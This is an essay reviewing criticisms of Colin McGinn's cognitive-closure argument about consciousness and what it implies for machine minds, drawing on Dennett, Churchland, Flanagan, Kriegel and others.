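# Criticisms of Colin McGinn's Views on Consciousness and Machine Minds

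## What McGinn claims about consciousness and machines

Colin McGinn, born in 1950, is a British philosopher who has taught at University College London, Oxford, Rutgers and the University of Miami. He is best known for claiming that consciousness, meaning experiences such as feeling a pain or seeing red, has an ordinary natural explanation that human beings will never be able to understand. He first published the argument for this claim in 1989, in the journal *Mind*. Some philosophers object that brain science can explain experience. Others doubt that anyone could show a question to be unanswerable. Engineers, neuroscientists and writers on artificial intelligence joined the dispute after McGinn reviewed books by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who forecasts conscious machines.

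### The 1989 argument

McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) begins by comparing the brain with the kidneys. Both consist of cells that feel nothing, yet only the brain gives rise to experience, and nobody can see why. Earlier philosophers had mostly answered in one of two ways. Some proposed a natural property of the brain that explains experience, which McGinn calls a constructive solution. His example is functionalism, which holds that what matters about a brain state is its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. Others appealed to an immaterial soul or to God. McGinn, by contrast, is sure that some natural property of the brain is responsible but thinks we can never identify it.

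Cognitive closure is the idea that lets him hold both beliefs. A type of mind M is cognitively closed to a property P, or to a theory T, if and only if M's ways of forming concepts cannot enable it to grasp P or understand T. A monkey presumably cannot form the concept of an electron, but that gives no reason to doubt that electrons exist. A creature may also recognize a problem that it is unable to solve. McGinn describes a "Humean" mind, named after David Hume, in which every idea copies some sense impression. Such a mind could notice that the temperature and pressure of a gas go together, and be puzzled by it, but could never arrive at the explanation, which involves molecules.

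This shows only that cognitive closure is possible. McGinn concedes that the long history of failure on the mind–body problem is suggestive but far from conclusive, so he needs a positive reason to think that humans are closed to its solution.

McGinn starts by arguing that consciousness has a natural explanation. Brain states cause conscious states, and he finds it implausible that this is a brute fact or a miracle. He compares it to the origin of life. We know that living things came from inorganic matter, and we infer that some natural account of the change exists whether or not anyone can give it. By the same reasoning, he argues, some natural property of the brain must account for consciousness, and some true theory must describe how. He calls the property P and the theory T. P is only a placeholder, and the rest of the paper is about whether a human mind could ever identify the property.

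Someone in pain knows the pain directly, but nothing in the pain reveals how it depends on neurons, and McGinn thinks that no amount of careful attention would change this. Analysing the concept of pain will not help either, any more than reflecting on the concept of life would explain how life comes from matter. He also argues that humans cannot conceive of what a bat experiences when it navigates by echo, just as a man born blind cannot grasp what it is to see red. We therefore could not understand even a full theory of how a bat's brain produces the bat's experience, because we would first have to understand the experience. McGinn concludes that even if humans could explain their own consciousness, they could not explain that of bats or Martians.

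Most optimists would look to the brain instead. Someone who looks into a living brain sees its shape, colour and texture, but not what its owner is experiencing. McGinn asks readers to imagine a perceptible feature of the brain, however strange, that would make it clear why the brain is conscious. He predicts that they will fail, as they would with a rock. He thinks this is because the senses present things in space, with spatial properties, whereas experience does not seem to consist of smaller spatial processes. We can understand how liquidity depends on molecules, by contrast, because we think of both the liquid and the molecules as things in space.

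McGinn accepts that science can go well beyond what people perceive, as quantum theory and cosmology do, but he argues that we cannot infer P from observations of the brain. He proposes a principle of homogeneity: when we introduce a theoretical concept to explain observations, it stays of the same general kind as the observations. We reached the concept of a molecule, for example, by imagining smaller versions of ordinary objects. If we extend what we see in the brain in the same way, we get only more spatial mechanisms. He argues that a freer style of inference does no better, because we need only physical causes to explain physical data. We do not need consciousness to explain those data, so we do not need the property that explains consciousness either.

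The argument depends most on this principle, which McGinn supports rather thinly. His only worked example is the molecule, and some concepts in physics, such as quantum spin, are hard to describe as scaled-down versions of anything anyone has seen. He also concludes only that P is out of reach for "empirical studies of the brain alone", which leaves open a method that compares brain data with people's reports of their experiences.

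McGinn considers a rival account of our bafflement. We might have the explanation of consciousness and still find it mysterious, because we know experience by introspection and the brain by perception, and no single faculty takes in both. He replies that nobody demands a single faculty for understanding a causal link between something we touch and something we see. He thinks the puzzlement would go if God simply revealed P, the property of the brain that explains consciousness. Nobody can test this, so this part of his reply rests on intuition.

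If we cannot discover P through introspection, perception or inference, then P is closed to human beings. McGinn is less sure whether it is closed to every possible mind. A mind that formed its concepts of brains and experiences independently of perception and introspection, somewhat as we think about numbers, might solve the problem easily. If no such mind is possible, then no one can solve the problem, and in 1989 he said he would not be surprised by that. He thinks greater intelligence of the human kind would not help our descendants, however large their frontal lobes grow, as long as they form their empirical concepts as we do. The comparison with numbers is a little awkward for him because it implies that humans can form some concepts without relying on either faculty, so he has to hold that we cannot form concepts of brains and experiences in this way.

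### A mystery for us and a mystery in nature

Facts about the brain, however many we collect, do not seem to explain why there is any experience. Philosophers call this the explanatory gap, and McGinn is trying to account for it. In the passage *Colin McGinn on the Emergence of Consciousness*, from his popular book *The Mysterious Flame* (1999), he argues that Darwin's theory does not close the gap. He locates the problem "in the raw materials", because consciousness looks like a new kind of reality and not a recombination of old ones, so it is unclear what there was for evolution to organise. He has also put this more bluntly. According to Prospect's *The mystery of consciousness*, McGinn thinks one might as well assert that "numbers emerge from biscuits".

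People who reject McGinn's conclusion can still accept the gap, or at least the puzzlement. In *Too Hard for Our Kind of Mind*, his review of McGinn in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed that we do not understand how anything material could be conscious, and doubted that clarifying our concepts would remove the confusion. McGinn's distinctive move is to infer a fact about us from the gap.

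In *Consciousness Demystified*, McGinn sets out that move with a thought experiment. He imagines a world in which nearly everyone has always regarded consciousness as magical. He thinks his colleagues there would call him an "anti-mysterian", and he would partly agree. They believe in an ontological mystery, one that belongs to consciousness itself, while he believes only in an epistemological one, which comes from the limited position of the people looking at it. He likens himself to someone who knows nothing of DNA or embryos but still insists that reproduction is all chemistry, with no divine spark. The comparison supports the claim that consciousness is natural, but not the claim that its explanation will stay hidden, since biologists eventually found the chemistry of reproduction.

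The same contrast appears in *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)*, a summary of his views by Robert Lawrence Kuhn, who presents the interview series *Closer to Truth*. McGinn checked the summary in June 2026. Kuhn reports that McGinn separates objective difficulty, which grows with the complexity of the thing, from subjective difficulty, which depends on who is trying to understand it. The nature of colour is a very hard problem for a blind man but not for sighted people. Language is objectively more complicated than pain and evolved later, but we find it easier to explain because we have better access to it.

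McGinn told Kuhn that his "mystery mongering" was fairly banal, and that everyone ignores the interesting part, his account of why the mystery exists and how this removes the philosophical problem. By the philosophical problem he means the pressure to choose among unpalatable views: that the mind is a separate substance, that it is nothing more than matter as we now describe it, that it does not exist, or that it is supernatural. If an ordinary explanation exists but is beyond our understanding, we don't have to accept any of these views. This removes the philosophical problem but leaves the scientific one, which is why he ended the 1989 paper by answering the question in its title with "No and Yes".

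McGinn presents the limit on human understanding as a plain consequence of biology. In his 2012 *New Statesman* essay *All Machine and No Ghost?*, he described human intelligence as a local and contingent product of evolution, built up from earlier forms that nobody would think omniscient. Most of his critics would accept this, but they dispute whether consciousness is one of the things our evolved minds cannot understand.

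### What follows for machines

McGinn wrote about machines before he published the closure argument in 1989. His essay "Could a Machine Be Conscious?" came out in 1987, and he included it in *The Problem of Consciousness* (1991) along with the 1989 paper. That paper does not discuss machines, but it has consequences for them.

McGinn's argument does not rule out a conscious artefact. P is a natural property, and McGinn says that consciousness arises from "certain organizations of matter". No step in his argument requires the matter to be alive or to have arisen naturally, so an artefact with P would be conscious. He even thinks consciousness is easy to produce by nature's standards. In 1989 he joked that in the manual God used to make the animals, the chapter on consciousness comes well before the difficult ones on mammalian reproduction and speech. More recently, as Kuhn reports, he has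 written that from an engineering point of view consciousness is "not that hard to construct". Evolution produced it without any understanding, so by the same reasoning a human engineer might produce it by luck.

On McGinn's account, an engineer could not build a conscious machine on purpose, because that would require knowing which features of the brain to copy. The features anyone can describe, such as wiring and patterns of firing, are the ones he thinks fail to explain experience. The engineer also could not tell whether an attempt had worked. McGinn holds that we cannot perceive consciousness by directing our senses at a brain, or even at the behaviour that expresses it. We can at least infer that other people are conscious from their likeness to us, but a machine is much less like us. If its experiences were unlike ours, we could not grasp what they were like, just as we cannot grasp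 what a bat's experiences are like.

McGinn went further in *The Mysterious Flame*, according to a reader's blog review, *The Mystery of the Flame* (2018). The review says he argues that running a program is not enough for a mind. On his view, a robot programmed to speak Italian does not understand Italian, and could say all the right things while experiencing nothing. The review first says McGinn flatly denies that robots can be conscious, but then gives a weaker version of his conclusion. In that version, the unknown property is probably organic, so consciousness in a metallic brain is highly improbable but not intrinsically impossible.

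Only the softer version is consistent with the 1989 argument, and even that is stronger than cognitive closure can support. If nobody can grasp P, nobody is well placed to estimate the odds that metal lacks it. Every uncontroversial case of consciousness is an animal, but until recently animals were the only serious candidates. The reviewer similarly objects that someone who cannot know what causes the mind should also be agnostic about dualism, the view that mind and matter are fundamentally different.

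McGinn's case against programs also has a gap. In a footnote to the 1989 paper, he assumes that all existing constructive solutions, which include functionalism, are inadequate, because he is addressing readers who still feel perplexed. A functionalist who thinks that consciousness is nothing more than the right causal organisation already has an outline of how to build a conscious machine, and the paper gives that person little independent reason to abandon it. McGinn seems to expect that seeing actual robots will help persuade people. In *Can Machines Think?*, a Time article that discusses the robot Cog, he remarked that "you start to see the limits of a concept once it gets realized".

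### The name "new mysterians"

McGinn calls his position transcendental naturalism because he holds that the explanation of consciousness belongs to nature but transcends our faculties. The label that stuck was "new mysterians", which the American philosopher Owen Flanagan coined on page 313 of the second edition of *The Science of the Mind* (1991). According to Kuhn, McGinn does not like it. The science journalist John Horgan, who met Flanagan, traces the label to Question Mark and the Mysterians, the 1960s rock group behind the song "96 Tears".

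Flanagan called these mysterians "new" to distinguish them from dualists, the "old mysterians," who thought that science could not explain consciousness because it has nonnatural properties and works on nonnatural principles. The new mysterians are naturalists who think the obstacle lies in the human mind. Flanagan was not one of them. He thought that we could understand consciousness by studying it from the inside as well as the outside.

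Writers have since applied the label "mysterian" to several other thinkers. They often include Thomas Nagel, whose 1974 essay on what it is like to be a bat influenced much of McGinn's paper, but McGinn read Nagel as more hopeful because Nagel thought we might learn to describe experience in objective terms. The label fits Noam Chomsky better, since McGinn took from him the distinction between problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. The mathematics writer Martin Gardner accepted the name. The psychologist Steven Pinker has said that he would bet on the mysterian view, though he allows that a future thinker of Darwin's or Einstein's stature might overturn it. McGinn had considered the same hope in 1989 but did not share it.

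## Flanagan, Dennett and Churchland on what science can explain

Several philosophers agree with McGinn that the brain produces consciousness by natural means, but think he gave up too early on explaining it. Owen Flanagan, who coined the name "new mysterians" in 1991, set out his alternative in *Consciousness Reconsidered* (1992). He calls it constructive naturalism, the view that consciousness is natural and that we can build a theory of it. According to Closer To Truth's *Flanagan's Constructive Naturalism*, he holds that consciousness is "neither miraculous nor terminally mysterious".

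### Flanagan's natural method

In *The Study of Consciousness*, Minaya lists the positions Flanagan was choosing between. Nonnaturalists deny that consciousness is a natural phenomenon. Principled agnostics think we do not yet understand what it would mean for naturalism to be true, because nobody knows what an objective account of subjectivity would look like. Eliminativists expect neuroscience to replace concepts such as subjective experience with better ones. Flanagan shares the naturalism of McGinn and the eliminativists, but he is optimistic about finding an explanation and insists that experience is what a theory has to explain.

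Flanagan holds that "consciousness" names a varied set of processes whose common feature is that someone experiences them. He expects different kinds of experience to depend on different networks of neurons. McGinn instead looks for one property, P, that would make the whole connection between brain and mind intelligible. If Flanagan is right, there may be no such property, and a theory of consciousness would consist of many smaller explanations. McGinn could reply that each explanation would still have to account for why a particular neural activity comes with any experience.

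Flanagan's "natural method" combines people's reports of how things seem to them, what psychologists learn about mental abilities, and what neuroscientists learn about the brain. Researchers adjust these accounts until they fit together. Any of them can be mistaken, including the first-person reports.

His example is an experiment that Nikos Logothetis and Jeffrey Schall published in 1989. They trained monkeys to report whether they saw a line moving up or down, and then showed each eye motion in a different direction. What the monkeys saw switched back and forth although the input to their eyes stayed the same. The researchers recorded from 66 neurons in a region that detects motion. Many followed the stimulation of the retina, but others followed the motion that the monkey reported. The researchers needed both the reports and the recordings to find out which neurons tracked what the animal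 saw. According to Minaya, Flanagan called combining evidence in this way "knowledge by triangulation".

The experiment does not explain why activity in the second group of neurons comes with seeing anything. It also assumes, as Flanagan acknowledges, that there is something it is like for a monkey to see. McGinn could accept the result as a correlation without changing his view. But the method does challenge his claim that we cannot infer P from observations of the brain. He argued that we need only physical causes to explain physical data. Flanagan's method includes experience in the data, so a theory that leaves experience out cannot explain all of the data. McGinn might answer that a monkey's report is only a physical movement with physical causes. That is a fair answer for monkeys, but a human researcher can look at the same display and know at first hand what the switch is like.

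Flanagan also thinks McGinn sets too high a standard for what counts as an intelligible explanation. Scientists regularly infer things they cannot observe from things they can. Physicists infer electrons from the trails that charged particles leave in the vapour of a cloud chamber. On its own, this example is a weak objection to McGinn. He accepts inferences of this kind, and an electron is easy enough to picture as a very small moving object, as his principle of homogeneity requires. Flanagan also needs the rest of his own method, because it gives scientists something besides physical data to reason from.

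The two men also seem to want different things from an explanation. In *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, McKilliam says that philosophers of mind tend to connect explanation with logical entailment and a satisfying feeling of understanding, while philosophers of science tend to ask whether a theory lets us predict how a system will behave in new conditions and fix it when it breaks. A theory could let us do both well and still leave consciousness looking somewhat mysterious.

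McGinn would not be content with such a theory, but his standard is not eccentric. Reviewing books by John Searle and the Churchlands for The New York Review of Books in the late 1990s, he treated the chemistry of liquid water as an example of a complete explanation, and he wants an equally complete explanation of consciousness. But some good science falls short of this standard. Physicists used Newton's law of gravity for two centuries without an agreed account of how one body could pull on another across empty space. Flanagan is therefore right that a successful theory can leave some puzzles unsolved, but he has not shown that McGinn asks for something science never provides.

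Mikael Leidenhag argued in *Zygon* in 2018 that Flanagan's own physicalism ends up as a form of mysterianism too. Flanagan does offer a research programme rather than a finished explanation. But a person can lack an explanation without believing that nobody will ever have one, which is the claim McGinn needs.

### Dennett on the level McGinn overlooked

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) reviewed McGinn's book *The Problem of Consciousness* for the *Times Literary Supplement* in *The Brain and its Boundaries*. He found its thesis incredible, ludicrous and, as a fellow philosopher, embarrassing. He objected that McGinn had worked out the limits of science from first principles without learning the new concepts in cognitive science, which studies the mind as an information-processing system. He did not dispute that some phenomena might forever defy human understanding. He contrasted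 McGinn with the physicist Richard Feynman, who said that nobody understood quantum physics but did not say that nobody ever would.

Dennett's best evidence comes from McGinn's own book, which argues that consciousness has a hidden structure we cannot reach by introspection or by studying the brain from outside. McGinn says that to explain it, we would need concepts at an intermediate level, "neither phenomenological nor physical", that make sense of the link between how an experience feels and the hardware of the brain. He thought that inventing such concepts was probably beyond us. Dennett replied that McGinn had given an excellent description of concepts that scientists were already developing, at what they call the "software" or "virtual machine" level.

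A program creates a virtual machine by making a computer behave like a different machine. For example, a phone can run a program that imitates an old games console. An engineer can describe the imitated console's memory and instructions without mentioning the phone's transistors, and the description would stay the same on a different chip. It also does not cover what the game is like for the player. According to Dennett, AI researchers favoured this level of description, and cognitive psychologists and computational neuroscientists were increasingly using it.

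These concepts fit the first half of McGinn's description well. They are also a problem for his principle of homogeneity, since nobody forms the idea of a subroutine by imagining smaller versions of the parts inside a computer. McGinn could object that programmers borrowed words such as "memory" and "instruction" from human life, so the concepts come from one side of the divide. But what programmers mean by "memory" no longer has anything to do with what remembering feels like.

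The second half of the description is harder to satisfy. McGinn said that the missing concepts would explain how "chunks of matter can develop an inner life", and Dennett's review does not show that virtual machines explain this. A description at the level of virtual machines might explain how someone picks out a ripe tomato and says it looks red. Whether it also explains the experience of red depends on whether anything remains to explain after we have accounted for everything the person can do. Dennett thinks nothing does, and he argued this at length in *Consciousness Explained*, published later in 1991. McGinn thinks something obviously does, and in his review of Searle and the Churchlands he remarked that computers can process information without any awareness.

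That remark may well be true of 1990s computers, but it does not settle whether a more elaborate program would be conscious. Dennett has found a candidate for the missing level, though he has not shown that it explains experience. Even an unproven candidate is a problem for McGinn, who claims that humans can never form the right concepts and so has to rule this one out. His 1989 paper does not do so, because it assumes that functionalism fails.

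Dennett also accused McGinn of getting the facts about blindsight wrong. In this condition, damage to the visual cortex leaves a person with a blind area in the visual field. Patients usually say they see nothing in that area, but they can sometimes guess correctly what is there. McGinn described a hypothetical patient who behaves "much like a sighted person" while believing she is blind, and suggested that real patients look as if they are having visual experiences. Dennett answered that real patients can do very little. An experimenter has to tell them when to guess and which two answers to choose between, and the difference between the stimuli has to be large and simple. Because they need this prompting, Dennett said, they look just like people who are experiencing nothing.

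This correction weakens McGinn's use of blindsight as evidence for a hidden structure. It also helps Dennett a little, because it suggests that people who lose visual experience lose most of what they could do by sight. It does not affect McGinn's main argument from 1989, which does not depend on blindsight.

Dennett's last complaint was about how McGinn argues. On pages 8 and 9 of the book he counted seven uses of "seem", each introducing a claim that someone trained in cognitive science would challenge. The word lets McGinn report how things strike him, which nobody needs to dispute, instead of making blunt assertions that need support. Dennett joked that McGinn had proved his case in a backhanded way, by showing that traditional philosophy of mind cannot explain consciousness on its own.

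Appearances matter here because a theory of consciousness has to explain how things seem to people. They can show that we are puzzled now, but not whether we always will be. McGinn became more cautious about claiming that our puzzlement is permanent. In the book that Dennett reviewed, he wrote that there is "something terminal about our perplexity". In *Problems in Philosophy*, McGinn (1993) claimed only that his hypothesis "may be true" and would make sense of a good deal, and he admitted that it cannot be demonstrated in the way people naturally demand.

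Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, goes further than Dennett and treats cognitive closure as an intuition, not a proper argument. He also criticises McGinn for disregarding the disciplines whose limits McGinn wants to define. The first charge is too harsh, because McGinn does argue from premises to a conclusion in his 1989 paper, although several of those premises are intuitions.

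### Churchland on arguing from ignorance

Patricia Churchland (1996), in *The Hornswoggle Problem*, accused philosophers of mistaking a lack of knowledge for a discovery. To hornswoggle someone is to trick them. Churchland is a philosopher who has long argued that understanding the mind requires understanding the brain. Her main target was David Chalmers, who had called consciousness the "hard problem" to set it apart from problems such as memory and attention, but she named McGinn among the philosophers who think neuroscience cannot deal with it. She set out their reasoning roughly as follows:

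- Premise: science understands very little about some phenomenon.
- Conclusion: therefore, we know that science can never explain it.

Logicians call this an argument from ignorance. The conclusion does not follow, and Churchland says that adding "I cannot imagine how anyone could explain it" does not help, because that is only a fact about the speaker. Her high school biology teacher defended vitalism, the belief that chemistry cannot account for life, on the grounds that he could not imagine how living things could come from dead molecules.

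She adds that people are bad at judging which problems will be hard. Astronomers once thought a small irregularity in Mercury's orbit was a minor annoyance, but it took Einstein's physics to explain it. They also thought finding out what stars are made of would be extremely hard, because nobody could collect a sample, until they learned to identify elements from the light they give off. Before 1953, many biologists believed they had to work out how proteins fold before they could explain how parents pass on traits. The structure of DNA gave them the basic explanation of heredity before protein folding was solved.

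Churchland also questions the assumption that consciousness would remain a mystery even if we could explain attention, short-term memory and similar functions. Some scientists think these functions are part of consciousness. For example, people can be unaware of something in front of them until they attend to it. If such a theory is wrong, she says, experiments should show it, and philosophers should not rule it out by definition. McGinn makes a similar assumption when he says no feature of the brain we can describe would explain experience.

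Part of Churchland's criticism does not apply to McGinn, because he agrees with her that the mystery is a fact about us and not about the universe. He also resembles her biology teacher only in part, since he does not think that consciousness needs anything beyond nature. He and Churchland disagree about whether our ignorance is temporary.

### The 2014 exchange

Churchland repeated the charge in her book *Touching a Nerve*, this time naming McGinn and Noam Chomsky as "naysayers" who infer that because nobody has explained consciousness, nobody can. McGinn reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books in April 2014. He agreed that the inference would be a blunder, like concluding that we will never know next month's weather because we do not know it now, but he denied having made it. He said he was arguing that specific features of consciousness and of human intelligence make our intelligence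 ill-equipped to understand consciousness. He compared this to saying that a blind man will never understand colour while he remains blind, or that someone who can memorise a seven-digit number will never memorise one with a thousand digits.

McGinn is right that his argument does not have the form Churchland describes. The 1989 paper starts from claims about introspection, perception and inference, and does not use ignorance as a premise. But his claim about perception rests partly on what readers can imagine finding in a brain, so Churchland's objection to arguments of that kind applies to it. His comparison with memory also makes his case seem stronger than it is. Psychologists can measure how many digits a person can remember, but nobody has similarly measured which concepts human beings can form.

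McGinn also complained that Churchland had misrepresented him as saying that nobody could ever find the brain mechanisms of consciousness. He thinks we may well discover which brain activities give rise to it, and suggests bursts of electrical activity in the central thalamus as a possible example. But he argues that the explanatory gap would remain, because this discovery would not tell us how electrical activity in cells can produce awareness. Churchland's reading is understandable, since McGinn had written in 1989 that we can never specify what it is about the brain that is responsible for consciousness. That claim is compatible with his later one only if we distinguish finding the activity from understanding why it produces consciousness.

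Churchland replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that neuroscientists already know that a structure associated with a function does not by itself explain it. When Watson and Crick worked out the structure of DNA, it did not reveal how cells make proteins. Biologists still had to discover the roles of RNA and ribosomes, but the structure was a huge step towards the mechanism. McGinn answered that even full knowledge of the mechanisms would not be enough, because consciousness appears to introspection to be a different kind of thing from brain activity. Dennett had criticised this sort of appeal to appearances in 1991. Churchland's example cannot prove that neuroscience will develop as genetics did, but it shows that finding a correlate can be an early stage of finding an explanation.

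They also argued about whether understanding the brain is enough for understanding the mind. Churchland said she had only ever called it necessary, and that psychology, genetics, anthropology and other sciences must also contribute. McGinn replied that if mental processes simply are brain processes, as she believes, understanding the brain must be sufficient. Churchland has the stronger argument here, because someone can understand one description of a process without understanding another description of the same process. For example, a person could know everything about the currents in a computer's circuits without realising that it was playing chess.

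### Pregnancy and colour vision

The best-known part of Churchland's letter concerns McGinn's comparison with the blind man. She took him to be complaining that an explanation of colour vision would not make a blind man see colours. She replied that we should not expect any explanation to do that, because experiencing colour and understanding how colour vision works depend on different parts of the brain. She said that she might likewise understand the mechanisms of pregnancy in great detail without expecting to become pregnant as a result.

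Churchland acknowledged that the point was not new. In 1996 she had used a version of it against Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows everything about how the brain works but has never seen a certain colour. Churchland found it unsurprising that Mary's knowledge would not produce the right activity in her visual cortex, and thought this had no bearing on whether science can explain the experience. Flanagan had also argued in *Consciousness Reconsidered* that a theory of an experience need not give that experience to those who understand it.

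Churchland took McGinn to be saying that a good theory of vision should make a blind man see, which McGinn called a complete misreading. His claim was that the blind man will not understand what colour vision is just by learning about the brain, because he needs to be acquainted with colour experiences. On McGinn's view, someone who went blind at thirty could understand a theory of seeing red, because she remembers what it was like even though she no longer sees it.

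The philosopher Robert Kirk objected, much as Churchland did, that McGinn relies on a mistaken idea of what explanatory theories are supposed to accomplish. In *On Understanding a Theory on Conscious Experiences*, Demircioğlu replies that Kirk misunderstands McGinn's argument, though he also discusses other ways of blocking it. The same defence works against Churchland, because McGinn says only that we must grasp what a theory is about before we can understand it, not that the theory must produce the experience.

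Churchland's reply works much better against the science writer Michael Shermer's argument in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness Is an Insoluble One* (2026). Shermer imagines trying to find out what it is like to be a dolphin by adding echolocation to his senses, strapping on a large fin and breathing through a snorkel. He says this might bring him a little closer, but he would have to be a dolphin to have the full experience, and then he would no longer be a human wondering about dolphins. He concludes that the hard problem is logically impossible to solve, since nothing can be both human and dolphin.

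This argument does treat having an experience as a condition for explaining it. By the same reasoning, a doctor who had never been pregnant could not explain pregnancy. Shermer agrees with Churchland that understanding how the brain works is different from experiencing it, but he draws the opposite conclusion. His argument shows at most that a human cannot have a dolphin's experiences while remaining human. It does not apply to his own experience of red, because he can have that without becoming anything else. He includes that experience in the hard problem, but his appeal to logic gives no reason to think that nobody could explain it.

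McGinn's comparison with the blind man has a similar limit. It may show that we could not fully understand a theory of a bat's experience, but sighted people know what it is like to see red. If they cannot understand how their brains produce that experience, the reason is not that they are unfamiliar with it. To explain the human case, McGinn has to rely on his other claim, that we cannot form the concept that links the experience to the brain.

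## Whether humans can ask a question they could never answer

McGinn thinks people understand the question of how the brain produces experience well enough to be baffled by it, yet could never understand the answer. His standard example of cognitive closure is a monkey that cannot form the concept of an electron. Dennett objected that the monkey cannot understand the question about electrons either, so it "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". He asked McGinn for a real example of a creature that definitely understands a question but could never understand its answer.

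### Questions and their possible answers

McGinn gave the examples of a man born blind, who cannot grasp what it is to see red, and humans, who cannot conceive of a bat's experiences. Dennett replied that McGinn had simply assumed both claims. McGinn also mentioned that children often appreciate a problem they cannot solve, but they may become able to solve it as they grow up.

Dennett thought that language made human closure even less likely. Noam Chomsky and Jerry Fodor, who both influenced McGinn, hold that a person can understand infinitely many sentences, and Dennett asked why these would not include the sentences that state the solution. But an infinite set of sentences can still leave some out, just as the even numbers leave out the odd ones. A person can also follow the grammar of a sentence about tensors without knowing what a tensor is.

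Uriah Kriegel, another philosopher of mind, argued in 2003 that the creature Dennett asked for is impossible. According to Işıkgil's *A Study on McGinn's Mysterianism* (2016), Kriegel pointed out that rats are never troubled by trigonometric problems precisely because they do not understand trigonometry. He then gave a more general argument about questions. The possible answers to "Does John love Mary?" are that he does and that he does not. Someone who could not understand either answer would not understand the question, though they could understand it without knowing which answer is right.

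Kriegel took this from the logic of questions, which distinguishes questions by their sets of possible answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most work on the meaning of simple questions defines them through their answers, although an alternative has appeared more recently. Bevandić (2017) explains in *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument* that Kriegel concluded that if we cannot conceive of anything that would solve the mind–body problem, we do not fully understand the problem. In that case, we should find out what the problem is before claiming that nobody can solve it. Kriegel agreed that we are deeply ignorant about consciousness, but he attributed this to missing discoveries rather than missing concepts.

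The philosopher Erhan Demircioğlu has defended McGinn on both points. In *On an argument from analogy for the possibility of human cognitive closure* (2016), he distinguishes linguistic from non-linguistic closure. A dog cannot grasp what it is for a day to be Tuesday, because that requires language. A colour-blind animal cannot grasp redness, but lack of language is not the reason, since animals that see red cannot understand questions about it either. If animals can be closed to something for reasons unrelated to language, having language does not guarantee that humans are open to everything. This argument keeps human closure possible but does not make it likely in the case of consciousness, because the colour-blind animal lacks a sense, while McGinn says we lack a concept.

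Demircioğlu (2017), in *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism*, answers Kriegel's argument about questions with counterexamples, which Bevandić and Işıkgil both describe. Someone who can count only to ten and has heard of kilograms but not pounds can understand the question "What is John's weight?" without understanding the answer "150 pounds". A child can ask where something is when the full answer would involve the theory of relativity. A colour-blind person can ask what it is like to see red.

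The strong version of Kriegel's principle looks false, but he could defend a weaker one, that to understand a question we must know what sort of thing would count as an answer. The person who knows only kilograms meets this condition, because they know that the answer will be an amount of weight. McGinn meets it too, since he says that the right theory would make the link between brain and consciousness no more remarkable than the link between the liver and bile. The weaker principle therefore doesn't count against his view.

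McGinn also has an account of how we can ask about things we cannot conceive. In *Cognitive Closure De Dicto and De Re*, McGinn (2021) says we may have no concept of a bat's experience and still be able to refer to it, because it exists around us and affects us. We can point to the bat and ask what its experience is like. In the same way, we can pick out P, the unknown property that explains consciousness, by describing what it does.

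Nobody has yet given the example Dennett asked for, though. The colour-blind person and the bat-watcher lack an experience, whereas McGinn needs a creature that asks for an explanation but lacks the concepts to understand one. Such a creature would be hard to find even if closure were common, because humans are the only animals known to ask for explanations, and we could confirm the case only if we already had the answer. The lack of examples is therefore weak evidence against closure, but it leaves McGinn without direct evidence for it.

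In *Interrogative Closure*, written nearly thirty years after he coined the term "cognitive closure", McGinn accepts something close to Kriegel's conclusion. He suggests that we only half understand the mind–body question. We say that the mind "depends on" the brain or "emerges from" it, but we borrowed these words from buildings, weather and chemistry. All we know is that changes in the brain accompany changes in the mind. We may have no concept for the true relation, which he calls R, so we can ask only a clumsy version of the right question. He thinks this may be one reason we cannot find the answer.

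This is a good reply to Kriegel, and it also explains why humans are baffled and monkeys are not. But it weakens McGinn's original case, which starts from the premise that brain states cause conscious states. If "cause" is a borrowed word that may not apply here, he is less entitled to that premise.

### Tools, and theories nobody can picture

Dennett also complained that McGinn had considered only the unaided brain. Nobody could do long division or calculus without paper or a blackboard, and Dennett thinks people extend their minds by handing much of the work to things they have made. McGinn can answer that paper helps people keep track of many steps, whereas his limit concerns which concepts they can form at all, just as a monkey could not form the concept of an electron even with a notepad.

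Tools do sometimes help people form concepts, however. Sixteenth-century Italian mathematicians calculated with square roots of negative numbers because the rules for manipulating the symbols gave correct results, but nobody found a satisfactory way to picture such numbers for more than two hundred years. This shows that McGinn cannot work out what people will be able to conceive just from what they perceive and introspect, though it does not show that symbols can help us conceive of P.

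The mathematicians also illustrate a distinction that Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, use against McGinn. People are representationally closed to something if they could never produce a true theory of it. They are psychologically closed to a theory if they could never find it intuitive, even if they had it. McGinn needs representational closure, because he says that the true theory of consciousness is out of reach. Vlerick and Boudry think he argues only for psychological closure, and that he conflates the two because "understanding" can mean either. They quote his remarks that material emergence is "numbingly difficult" to make sense of and that "the head spins", but a scientist who reacts this way to a theory may still have the right one.

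Their example is quantum superposition, in which a particle is, loosely speaking, in two places at once. Physicists can demonstrate it by sending electrons one at a time towards a barrier with two narrow slits. Each electron makes a single dot on a screen behind the barrier, but after many thousands of electrons the dots form stripes. Electrons almost never land in the gaps between the stripes, but they start landing there if the physicists close either slit.

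To predict this, physicists give each route to a point on the screen a number called an amplitude. In the full theory these are complex numbers, but ordinary positive and negative numbers are enough to show the idea. To find the probability that an electron reaches the point, physicists add the amplitudes and square the result:

- With one slit open and an amplitude of 0.1, the probability is 0.1² = 0.01.
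- With both slits open and amplitudes of 0.1 and 0.1, it is (0.1 + 0.1)² = 0.04.
- With both slits open and amplitudes of 0.1 and −0.1, it is (0.1 − 0.1)² = 0.

In quantum theory, giving an electron a second way to reach a point can stop it from arriving there. We can picture waves cancelling each other like this, but not something that always arrives as a single dot. Students can still learn the rule that predicts this in an afternoon, and experiments confirm it. If quantum theory is broadly true, people have a true theory that they may never find intuitive.

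A theory of consciousness might be similar. Suppose neuroscientists found equations that correctly predicted a person's experiences from their brain activity, including experiences nobody had yet reported. People might use the equations for centuries and still find it strange that they were true. McGinn would say that such equations only list correlations, but one could make much the same complaint about the rule for amplitudes, which does not explain why electrons obey it.

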